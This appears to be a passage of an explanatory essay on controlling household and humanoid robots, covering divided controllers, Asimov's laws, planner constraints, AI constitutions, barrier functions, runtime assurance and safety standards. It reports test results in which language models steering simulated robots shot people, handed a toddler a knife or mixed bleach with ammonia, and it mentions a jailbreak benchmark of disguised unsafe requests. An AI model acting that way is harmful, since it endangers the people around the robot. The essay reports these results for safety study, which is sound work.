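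An overall ranking can also hide opposite strengths. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* breaks down the scores on RoboDojo, where GPT-6 Astra briefly held first place. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best dedicated policies were more precise but did worse when a task varied in meaning. A few more precision tasks among the benchmark's 42 could have put another model first. Playground's data suggest that the weakness in precision is shrinking quickly, since the leading policy's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the three months to November.

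### One controller for all the legs or one for each

The tests with language models compare large systems that differ in many ways. Experiments on walking come closer to changing only the division of control, because researchers can use the same method, usually reinforcement learning, to train either one policy for the whole body or one for each leg.

*Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller of a Hexapod Robot* (Schilling, Konen and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of controlling a simulated six-legged robot, one with a separate policy for each leg and the other with a single policy for all six. The robot learned faster and walked better with separate policies.

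One reason is that each policy has less to search through. Suppose a four-legged robot has two motors in each leg and each motor has three possible commands. A central policy chooses among 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations at every step, while the policy for one leg chooses among 3² = 9. The four legs together can still produce all 6,561 combinations, but no single policy has to learn about them all.

In a later study, *Decentralized control and local information for robust and adaptive decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schilling, Melnik and colleagues compared eight controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, ranging from fully central to fully separate. The divided controllers learned faster than the central ones and eventually performed as well. Their training was also less sensitive to the choice of settings. An intermediate controller, in which each leg had its own policy but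 also received information from its two neighbours, performed best on uneven ground that the robot had not met in training.

The comparison by Schilling and colleagues is some of the most direct evidence for autonomous subsystems, specifically ones that share information. However, it changed slightly more than how control was divided. Schilling and colleagues attribute part of the faster learning to penalties applied separately to each leg, which gave each policy clearer feedback about its own mistakes.

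Dividing a controller by leg also requires an engineer to choose the division in advance. *Decentralized Motor Skill Learning for Complex Robotic Systems* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds, during training, which groups of motors can work separately. In a single network, an unusual reading from one joint can disturb the commands to every motor. On four-legged and humanoid robots, the divided policies coped better with the failure of individual motors and transferred to new tasks, without losing performance.

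A central controller can still work for walking. Figure's S0, for example, is a single network that commands the motors of a whole humanoid. Walking suits separate policies unusually well because the legs all serve the same goal and the ground gives each of them immediate feedback. Folding a sheet suits them less well because the two hands have different jobs at any moment, and controlling each hand requires information about what the other is about to do.

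### The missing comparison

For household work, a fair test would build several controllers from the same pretrained model, with the same robot data, total size and computing power. One would be an undivided policy. A second would have a planner and an executor trained together, and a third would have the same two parts trained separately. A fourth would send its parts only a mode and a target, and leave them to coordinate the movement among themselves. The household tests described here do not include the fourth design, so they provide no evidence on whether non-specific commands are enough for work with the hands.

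The test would also need people and objects that move while the planner is computing. In a still scene, an 18-second planning delay hardly affects performance, so the results will favour slow central planning more than they would in a busy kitchen.

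## Why general laws of behaviour are hard to write

The owner of a household robot will expect it to follow some rules everywhere, such as hurting nobody and breaking nothing, however engineers divide control. General laws are attractive in an open-ended environment because designers would not have to plan for each kitchen separately if a law held in all of them. Such laws are hard to write because of the frame problem, the qualification problem, and the gap between words such as "harm" and what sensors measure.

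### What a law has to cover

The frame problem is the problem of stating everything an action leaves unchanged, and it grows quickly with the size of the robot's model. Suppose a robot has 50 actions and a model of the kitchen with 200 facts. Picking up a plate changes where the plate is, but it doesn't follow by logic alone that the oven is still off. A designer who wrote this out in full would need a statement for every pair of action and fact, or 10,000 statements. If each action changed four facts, 9,800 of the statements would record that nothing had changed. The STRIPS planner needs only the other 200 because it assumes that an action changes nothing beyond what its description lists. This works only if each description is complete. If the robot carries off a tray of cups and the description lists only the tray, the model still places the cups on the table.

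The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition under which a rule fails. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) includes some common-sense rules for robots, one of which is to carry a wine glass upright. But a robot loading a dishwasher should put an empty glass in upside down. If the glass still has wine in it, the robot should keep it upright, unless it is emptying the wine into the sink. Each exception has its own exceptions, and nobody knows when the list is complete.

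The third difficulty is that robots can measure force, distance, temperature and the colours in an image, but no sensor measures harm. A push of 30 newtons may be harmless to an adult and dangerous to a baby, and a robot can seriously hurt someone with a nut allergy by gently handing them a biscuit that contains nuts. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed a law against injuring humans because it could avoid people, when it actually avoided sources of heat. Such a robot would also keep away from a hot kettle, and it might fail to detect a person in a thick coat.

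### Asimov's laws as a specification

According to Clarke, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov formulated his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in full in the short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. An engineer who used them as a specification would soon need information that they do not contain.

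| Phrase | What the robot would need | Household case |
|---|---|---|
| "Injure" (First Law) | A definition | Pulling out a splinter hurts |
| "Through inaction" (First Law) | A prediction of what happens if it does nothing | A child is climbing towards a shelf |
| Both halves of the First Law together | A comparison of harms | Knocking the child over would keep it away from hot oil |
| "Orders given by human beings" (Second Law) | A definition of who may order what | A toddler asks for a knife |
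| "Conflict with the First Law" (Second Law) | A prediction of what the order will lead to | Someone who has been drinking asks for the car keys |
| "Protect its own existence" (Third Law) | A comparison of possible damage with the value of the order | A dish is stuck in a hot oven |

In "Runaround", a robot named Speedy cannot settle whether an order outweighs a danger. It has been told to collect fuel, but there is danger at the fuel pool. The order pulls it in and the danger pushes it back, so it circles the pool until a man puts himself at risk and the First Law overrides both. Arkin's robot stopped between two chairs for much the same reason. Strictly ranking the Second Law above the Third would have avoided the loop, but it would also make a robot destroy itself to carry out a trivial order.

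Asimov's later stories also change the definitions. Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* notes that in "The Evitable Conflict" the machines that run the world's economy interpret the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole. This foreshadows a later "Zeroth Law", which could allow a robot to harm one person for the greater good.

The two halves of Asimov's First Law, which forbid a robot to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm through inaction, can conflict. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), language models controlled a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. In one scene the robot came across a man beating a warehouse worker. Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Shooting the attacker breaks the first half of the law, and driving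 past breaks the second. In another scene GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, which the First Law forbids on any reading.

### "Do no harm" for a planner

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn part of the First Law into something a planner could check. They let people name the conditions that matter, and they define two ways for a plan to respect them. W₀ is the state of the world when the robot receives its order, Wⱼ is the state after its j-th action, and Wₙ is the state at the end. C is a condition, x is anything C might apply to, and ⊨ means "makes true".

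A plan satisfies **dont-disturb(C)** if, for every x and every step j,

if W₀ ⊨ C(x), then Wⱼ ⊨ C(x)

A plan with the goal G satisfies **restore(C)** if, for every x,

if W₀ ⊨ C(x), then Wₙ ⊨ C(x) or G ⊨ ¬C(x)

A dont-disturb constraint forbids the robot to make C false at any point. A restore constraint lets the robot make C false while carrying out an order, but the robot must make C true again by the end unless the order itself requires the change. With restore(closed(drawer)), a robot may open the drawer to fetch the scissors but has to shut it again, unless the owner asked for it to stay open. A dont-disturb constraint overrides an order, and an order overrides a restore constraint.

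Both definitions compare the world with how the robot found it. If the medicine cabinet is already unlocked, the robot need not lock it. A robot that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another. Ordinary rules about how the world must be can conflict, and no general procedure can always determine whether they do.

Suppose the owner wants every document on the desk to be either scanned or still in existence, which is dont-disturb(scanned(p) ∨ exists(p)), and then tells the robot to clear the desk. The planner considers shredding a letter. This would make the second half false, so it would violate the constraint if nobody had scanned the letter. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses to a threat of this kind:

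1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage. A chair leg can't newly scratch a floor that is already scratched there.
2. **Confront.** If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner prevents the condition. If the chair scratches the floor only when its feet are bare, the robot first fits felt pads.
3. **Evade.** The planner makes another part of the constraint true, for instance by scanning the letter before shredding it.
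4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way, such as putting the letter in a folder.

The time needed to check an action against a constraint grows in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the number of terms in the constraint. Checking an action with six effects against a constraint with two terms takes about 12 comparisons. Checking it against 500 such constraints takes about 6,000, which a computer finishes almost at once. The effect of constraints on the search for a plan is harder to predict. Ruling out actions can shorten the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop searching.

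Tidying up takes more computation. The planner first finds a safe plan for the order, then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan disturbs. It also has to check the clean-up actions, since wiping the worktop may drop crumbs on the floor. If most actions are easy to undo and the clean-up goals don't interfere with one another, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of those goals. Weld and Etzioni found this to be true in the cases they studied, but their approach cannot guarantee a tidy result, because the planner may choose a method that makes a permanent mess when another would have made none.

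They considered letting the planner score every outcome by its value, so it could weigh one harm against another. The planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They also considered reactive robots like Brooks's, but objected that engineers would have to design safe reactions for each goal the robot might receive, and redesign them for each owner with a different idea of harm.

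The method assumes complete and correct information about the starting state, actions with entirely predictable effects, and a robot that is the only cause of change. Most of these assumptions do not hold in a kitchen. The method also inherits the frame problem, because every action's description must list everything the action changes. If nobody wrote down that carrying off a tray moves the cups on it, a constraint meant to protect the cups will not stop the robot from taking the tray. The method also leaves "harm" undefined, since a person has to supply each C.

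Weld and Etzioni do not formalise "through inaction". They suggest extending the constraints to other agents, so that the robot would try to prevent Sam's violations as well as its own, but they see serious problems. The robot does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might put away his ingredients while he is cooking, which they expect people to find extremely annoying. It might also refuse useful work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent.

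### A robot that predicts harm

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that acts to prevent harm. They used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with one as the rescuer and another in place of a human. A square of floor 60 cm wide represented a hole. Every half second, a simulator predicted what both robots would do over the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by the rescuer.

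The controller then rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The paper gives this example, in which a person is walking towards the hole.

| Rescuer's action | Danger to the rescuer | Danger to the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
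| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The rescuer uses one rule to choose among the actions. If they are all equally safe for the person, it takes the one that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the one that is least dangerous for the person, which here is to drive into the person's path. The engineers had already decided how to compare the harms when they rated a collision 4 and a fall 10. For a frail 90-year-old beside a single low step, they might have to swap the two ratings.

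When one robot was in danger, the rescuer diverted it from the hole in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. In the remaining 42%, about 14 runs, it saved neither. In one such run, the predictions favoured neither robot, so the rescuer tried to reach both and got to neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering in *On internal models, part 2* (2014). The rescuer succeeded in other runs because small random differences in the starting positions and times made the danger to one robot show up first.

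A designer could probably cure most of the dithering by having the rescuer choose one robot at random to save and stick to that choice. The larger limitation is how much the rescuer depended on what the team provided. An external tracking system located the robots, a laptop ran the simulator, and the simulator's model of the arena was fixed, so the rescuer couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. The team also defined "harm" as entering one square of floor. Winfield and colleagues show that a robot can act on predicted consequences in real time once somebody has defined harm, but they do not claim that it is ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept.

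### Constitutions for robots

When roboticists were asked about Asimov's laws in 2009, they objected that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote this objection because vision-language models (VLMs) have made it outdated. An engineer can now put rules in ordinary language, which the researchers call a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt, and the model checks each instruction against them.

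One method generates rules from examples of things going wrong. Given an ordinary photograph from a home or office, a vision-language model (VLM) suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The VLM then invents several contexts for the new picture, writes good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. Context matters because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. Hospital injury reports are a second source of cases.

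The same process produced the first ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules, but the model still disagreed with people about one time in six. The team also had a model automatically amend the rules after considering cases in which they would give the wrong answer. This raised agreement under one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make its rules more general. Automatic amendment is a practical response to the qualification problem because it finds exceptions faster than a person could, but it can't show that none remain.

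The length of a constitution involves a trade-off. A very short one, such as "do what is best for humanity," depends on the underlying model being aligned with human interests. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed rules worked better when the model was compromised or hostile. They don't recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ from place to place.

Later versions of the benchmark test more than agreement about instructions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which asks models to judge the risk of injury, respect the limits of a particular robot body, and find the last moment in a video at which someone could have prevented an accident. Models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. *ARC* (2026) reports that, in the same work, no model reasoned adequately about the constraints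 of a specific robot body, and the smaller models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

The newest scores come from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of unsafe requests disguised as acceptable ones, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives the scores as 98.8% and 73.5%. Both articles rely on the company's figures. It is unclear why the figures differ, but either pair shows a large improvement.

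Behaving safely takes more than resisting tricks. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately measure whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 based on a longer sequence of events. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got the whole decision right in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones.

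### Knowing a rule and keeping it

A robot may also break a well-written rule. In a bonus task of Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, the models had to load a fragile dish into the dishwasher, and the instructions warned them that it could break. Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of the nine models broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the overall leader. None of the three difficulties explains this, because the instructions named the dish and stated the danger, and a broken dish is easy to define. The models had trouble grasping anything in that test, so they probably broke the dish through clumsiness, which a better-worded rule would not have prevented.

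Sometimes a model fails earlier, because it doesn't connect the rule with what is in front of the robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate is not a reliable guide to ordinary use. But the difference between the written and simulated results suggests that a model can pass a written test of a rule and still break the rule when it controls a robot.

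The wording of an order may matter as well. Robocurve asked models to carry out five hazardous jobs with real robot arms, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the 80 others, which included putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. GPT-6 Astra refused two of those 80. Only the doll request named a violent act, but it was also the only scene with a human-like target, so the test can't show which made the difference.

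### Rewards and demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, the engineer writes a reward function instead of a law. The function scores what happens, and the robot learns whatever earns a high score. A reward can weigh one harm against another, which dont-disturb cannot, but it gives no weight to anything its author forgot. If a robot earns a point for each object it clears from the floor and loses ten for each one it breaks, it loses no points for throwing away the owner's post. The engineer therefore still has to list the side effects that matter.

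An engineer can instead train a model to predict which outcomes people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. This replaces the definition of harm with examples of people's judgements, which helps with concepts that people recognise more easily than they define. However, it remains unclear how the model will handle cases that nobody judged. The first ASIMOV dataset contained about 2.9 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels.

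A robot can learn some rules from demonstrations without anyone writing them down. A person controlling a robot remotely will habitually keep a knife's point away from other people, and a policy can learn this from the recordings. But it can do so only if other people appear in them, and it may learn the wrong lesson, as policies did when every demonstration moved food from the refrigerator to the microwave. Recordings of accidents would help, but researchers can't let robots hurt people to collect them, which is one reason Sermanet and colleagues generate pictures of dangerous scenes. Even the labels on π0.7's failed attempts depend on someone's view of what counts as a mistake.

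Both methods therefore move the difficulty from writing a law to choosing scores, labels and examples. This helps most in situations that resemble the training data. The drawback is that an owner cannot read and delete a learned behaviour stored in billions of parameters the way they could a written rule.

### Rules plus judgement

The best reply to these difficulties is that people use rules despite them. No parent gives a babysitter a complete list of rules. "Don't let her near the stove" works because the babysitter understands what the rule is for, and would carry the child past the stove if the other way out were on fire. A robot with enough judgement could use incomplete rules in the same way.

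Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its language models. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can try to be ethical without first settling the hard philosophical questions. The company also keeps a few hard constraints in case its attempt to give Claude good values fails. Anthropic wrote the document for its general models, not specifically for robots, and acknowledges that the models may not always behave as it describes.

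The reply refutes the argument that a robot needs complete laws before it can behave acceptably, but it doesn't show that today's robots have the judgement to fill the gaps. A babysitter has spent years learning what hurts and what breaks, can usually tell when a situation is strange enough to phone the parents, and is responsible for the result. The example of the toddler and the knife suggests that good judgement in writing is a poor guide to judgement in a physical situation. Google DeepMind has begun to test whether a model can tell when a situation is strange enough to ask for help. It describes ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, as a benchmark partly for how a model resolves uncertainty (Google DeepMind, 2026).

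*ARC* objects that such a benchmark covers a model's behaviour only under test conditions, and does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For now, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users in the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 not to rely on its robot models for safety-critical work, including anywhere that safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. This warning would seem to cover work in a kitchen where there is a toddler and a knife.

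## What written rules can guarantee

Engineers can prove that a robot will obey some narrow rules, such as stopping before it reaches a wall, although nobody can write a complete law against harm. Such a proof holds in every room that meets its assumptions, including ones the designers never saw. It also holds whether a planner, a set of reflexes or a neural network chooses the movements.

### Barrier functions

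A barrier function, h, turns a rule into a number that a program can compute from the robot's state. It is positive when the robot is inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If a robot must stay 0.2 metres from a table, h can be its distance from the table minus 0.2. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual condition, which a controller has to satisfy at every moment:

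ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The condition lets the robot approach the limit, but more and more slowly. If α is 1 per second, a robot with h = 2 metres may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and one with h = 0.5 metres at up to 0.5 metres per second. At the greatest permitted speed, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), so with the same α, a robot that starts one metre from the limit is still 37 cm from it after one second and 5 cm after three.

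A safety filter applies this condition to commands from another controller. Many times a second, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

Here u₀ is the command from the other controller, and u is the command that goes to the motors. If u₀ satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. Suppose h is 0.5 and a policy's command would move the robot towards the table at 0.8 metres per second and along it at 0.3. The filter cuts the first speed to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

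The guarantee requires the robot to start inside the limit. It also requires that some available command satisfies the condition at every safe state, as *Constructive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Underactuated Systems* (2026) sets out for mechanical systems. Weak brakes can leave the robot without such a command. A robot that always approaches at the greatest permitted speed must decelerate at α times its speed. At 1 metre per second, that is 1 m/s² if α is 1 and 4 m/s² if α is 4, so brakes that manage only 2 m/s² would be too weak when α is 4. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives ways to check for such conflicts in advance, but only for linear systems.

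A robot can obey the rule and still stop doing its job, because the guarantee covers only the limit. If its goal is directly behind the table, the smallest change to "drive straight ahead" that obeys the rule is to slow down, so the robot stops in front of the table. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create several unwanted resting points like this, and that the robot may return to some of them after a nudge, as Arkin's robot did between its two chairs. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also analyses filtered systems that repeat the same loop or keep moving further away.

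### Room to stop

A real robot cannot change speed instantly, so a useful barrier function has to include its stopping distance. If v is the speed, T the delay before the brakes act and a the braking, the robot needs

vT + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 m/s² travels 0.25 metres while braking. A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking adds 0.1 metres, and a delay of 0.5 seconds adds 0.5 metres.

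| Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.35 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 0.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 1.20 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.00 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 m/s² (wet floor) | 0.60 m |

The engineer can then define h as the gap to the nearest obstacle minus this stopping distance. The delay includes sensing, computing and motor response. At 18.6 seconds per response, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that relied on GPT-6 Astra to brake would need almost 19 metres to stop. A rule about distance therefore has to run in a fast layer, whatever sits above it.

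If a person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover another 0.6 metres while the robot in the first row is stopping, so the gap has to be 0.95 metres. The person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also leave a complex controller unverified and check its commands while the robot runs, which is called runtime assurance. One common form, Simplex, switches between two controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a complex controller, a simple backup, a monitor that detects approaching violations, and logic that selects which controller's output reaches the motors. The complex controller may be a neural network or even a human pilot. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

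Under the Simplex rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), a monitor predicts the state one time step ahead. If that state is safe, the monitor allows the complex controller's command. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. For a moving robot, "safe" must mean that the backup could still prevent an accident from that state.

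Suppose a monitor checks every 0.1 seconds on the robot that needs 0.35 metres to stop. When the robot is 0.50 metres from a wall, one more step would leave 0.40 metres, which is enough to stop, so the policy keeps control. At 0.40 metres, one more step would leave only 0.30, so the backup takes over and brakes, and the robot stops 0.05 metres from the wall. The engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the braking routine, but not the billions of parameters in the policy.

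*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues for Simplex where computing power is scarce and time is short. Barrier filters must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and their output can chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth. Gradually blending two controllers avoids an abrupt switch but is harder to verify.

Simplex becomes more complicated when several subsystems share the body. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. Without these contracts, an emergency response in one component can disrupt another. For example, if an arm can keep a tray level only while the wheels slow at less than 1 m/s², a backup controller that brakes at 2 m/s² to avoid a wall will spill the drinks on the tray.

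### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | Barrier filter | Simplex backup |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How each command changes h | Where the next command leads, and what the backup can do from there |
| Sensors | Timely values for everything in h, such as distance and speed | Timely values for everything in the prediction |
| Safe state | At every safe state, some available command satisfies the condition | The backup can reach a safe state and stay there |

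The first assumption fails on a wet floor. If the engineer allowed 0.35 metres for stopping but the wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s, even though its software followed the rule exactly. The second assumption fails if the sensors miss a glass door, because the filter then calculates h from the wall behind the door and lets the robot drive into the glass.

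Engineers can allow for known errors by planning for the worst case. If distance errors can reach 5 cm and braking can be as weak as 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.65 metres to stop instead of 0.35. To stop within the original 0.35 metres, it would have to slow from 1 m/s to 0.68 m/s everywhere, including on dry floors. Moving obstacles need a similar allowance. In *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), h can change with time as well as with the robot's position, but a designer still has to assume a maximum speed for a dog. These margins make the guarantee more robust but slow the robot down, and they help only with errors the designers anticipated.

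### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

Whole robots need far more written code than a filter does. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, whose finals the US defence research agency held in 2015, showed how such code fails. Robots had an hour per run for tasks such as driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, using a drill and climbing stairs. Engineers had written planners for these particular tasks, software kept the robots balanced, and remote operators located objects and corrected footsteps. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own unusually candid reports of what went wrong.

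| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Operator error | Each of the top six teams made a major error that led to a fall, a reset or long delay, or a failed task |
| Sensing | One robot's estimate of the ground level was 4 cm out, and it fell coming off the rough terrain |
| Small changes in the task | A drill bit slightly longer than the one in practice caused problems for KAIST, the winning team |
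| Software bugs | Three teams had bugs that caused falls or poor performance, despite extensive tests on replicas of the course |
| Hardware | Forearm motors overheated and shut down |

Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Some falls did serious damage, and IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows one Atlas, a humanoid that several teams used, leaking hydraulic fluid. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that fast movement caused the falls, although hurrying did cause operators to make mistakes. They came to attribute the robots' good performance, and many of the failures, to the operators.

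They also doubt that formal verification would have helped much, because a proof's assumptions usually leave out much of what can go wrong. Their own models of the robots had missed the effects of heat, bending links, ageing materials, and changes in friction from dust and leaking oil. The same doubt applies to barrier functions, because a proof that a robot can stop in 0.35 metres holds only if its estimate of the brakes is accurate.

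The layers also caused trouble. The slow planner used a simplified model of the body, so it could not plan around problems the model left out, such as an ankle reaching the end of its travel. Modeling the full body would have made the planner too slow. When a foot touched down or slipped, the equations in the team's whole-body controller changed abruptly, and so did its commands. To address this, the team phased in the changes.

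Yet some simple written rules worked very well. Atkeson and his co-authors belonged to the WPI-CMU team, whose robot completed both runs without falling. Its software continually estimated the capture point, roughly where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest, and corrected the estimate for outside forces. If the result suggested a fall, the robot stopped what it was doing. It once nearly pushed itself over while drilling, but froze in time for an operator to restore its balance. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, credits this combination of error detection, stopping and human help with avoiding catastrophe.

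The Challenge shows that rules can pass long tests on a copy of a course and still fail on the course itself. The evidence is limited, though, because teams volunteered their reports, and Atkeson and colleagues were assessing a contest in which they had competed. The Challenge also can't show whether learned controllers would have done better, and trained networks such as Figure's S0 have since replaced some hand-written code.

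### When switching off is dangerous

The WPI-CMU robot could freeze safely because its motors still had power and kept it balanced. Switching off the motors is usually a good response to almost any fault in a welding arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. The same robot moving at 0.25 metres per second has less than 2 joules of kinetic energy. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore be far more dangerous than the movement it interrupts.

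An engineer could have the robot kneel or sit before it switches off, but that takes time, space and working motors. It may not be possible on a staircase, or when the fault is in a knee. This is the weakest point in applying runtime assurance to a humanoid, because the backup controller has to keep the robot balanced and so is no longer simple.

Most robot standards still assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active control, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). ISO 10218:2025, which covers industrial robots, is a good example of what these standards handle well. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, it requires an emergency stop and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. It also offers two main protections where people and robots share a space. Speed and separation monitoring keeps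 them apart, using the same kind of calculation as the stopping example. Power and force limiting permits contact but caps the force and pressure, and distinguishes between trapping a hand and pushing an arm that can move away.

The European Union recognised ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026 as a way to show compliance with its current machinery law. The standard does not cover robots in homes, however, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) excludes service robots and consumer products from its scope. Those come under ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

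A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will deal with balancing robots. The proposal for it stated that ISO had no safety standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in about May 2028. Even then it will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out. ISO excludes household robots, including those used near children and pets, and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482.

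### Software under European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Under the regulation, a safety component can consist of software alone. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A hand-written distance filter would not fall into that category, so manufacturers have a legal as well as a technical reason to put a written rule beneath a learned policy.

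CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published* describes how the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position. A humanoid's designers would have to decide what that position is. The Regulation also excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so whether it covers a household robot may depend on how the law classifies the robot.

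The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Critics object that this leaves a gap, and Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* points out that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules. Its example is a forklift that never brakes because its AI fails to recognise a worker. A correct braking rule could not prevent this sensing failure.

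### Speed, force and distance

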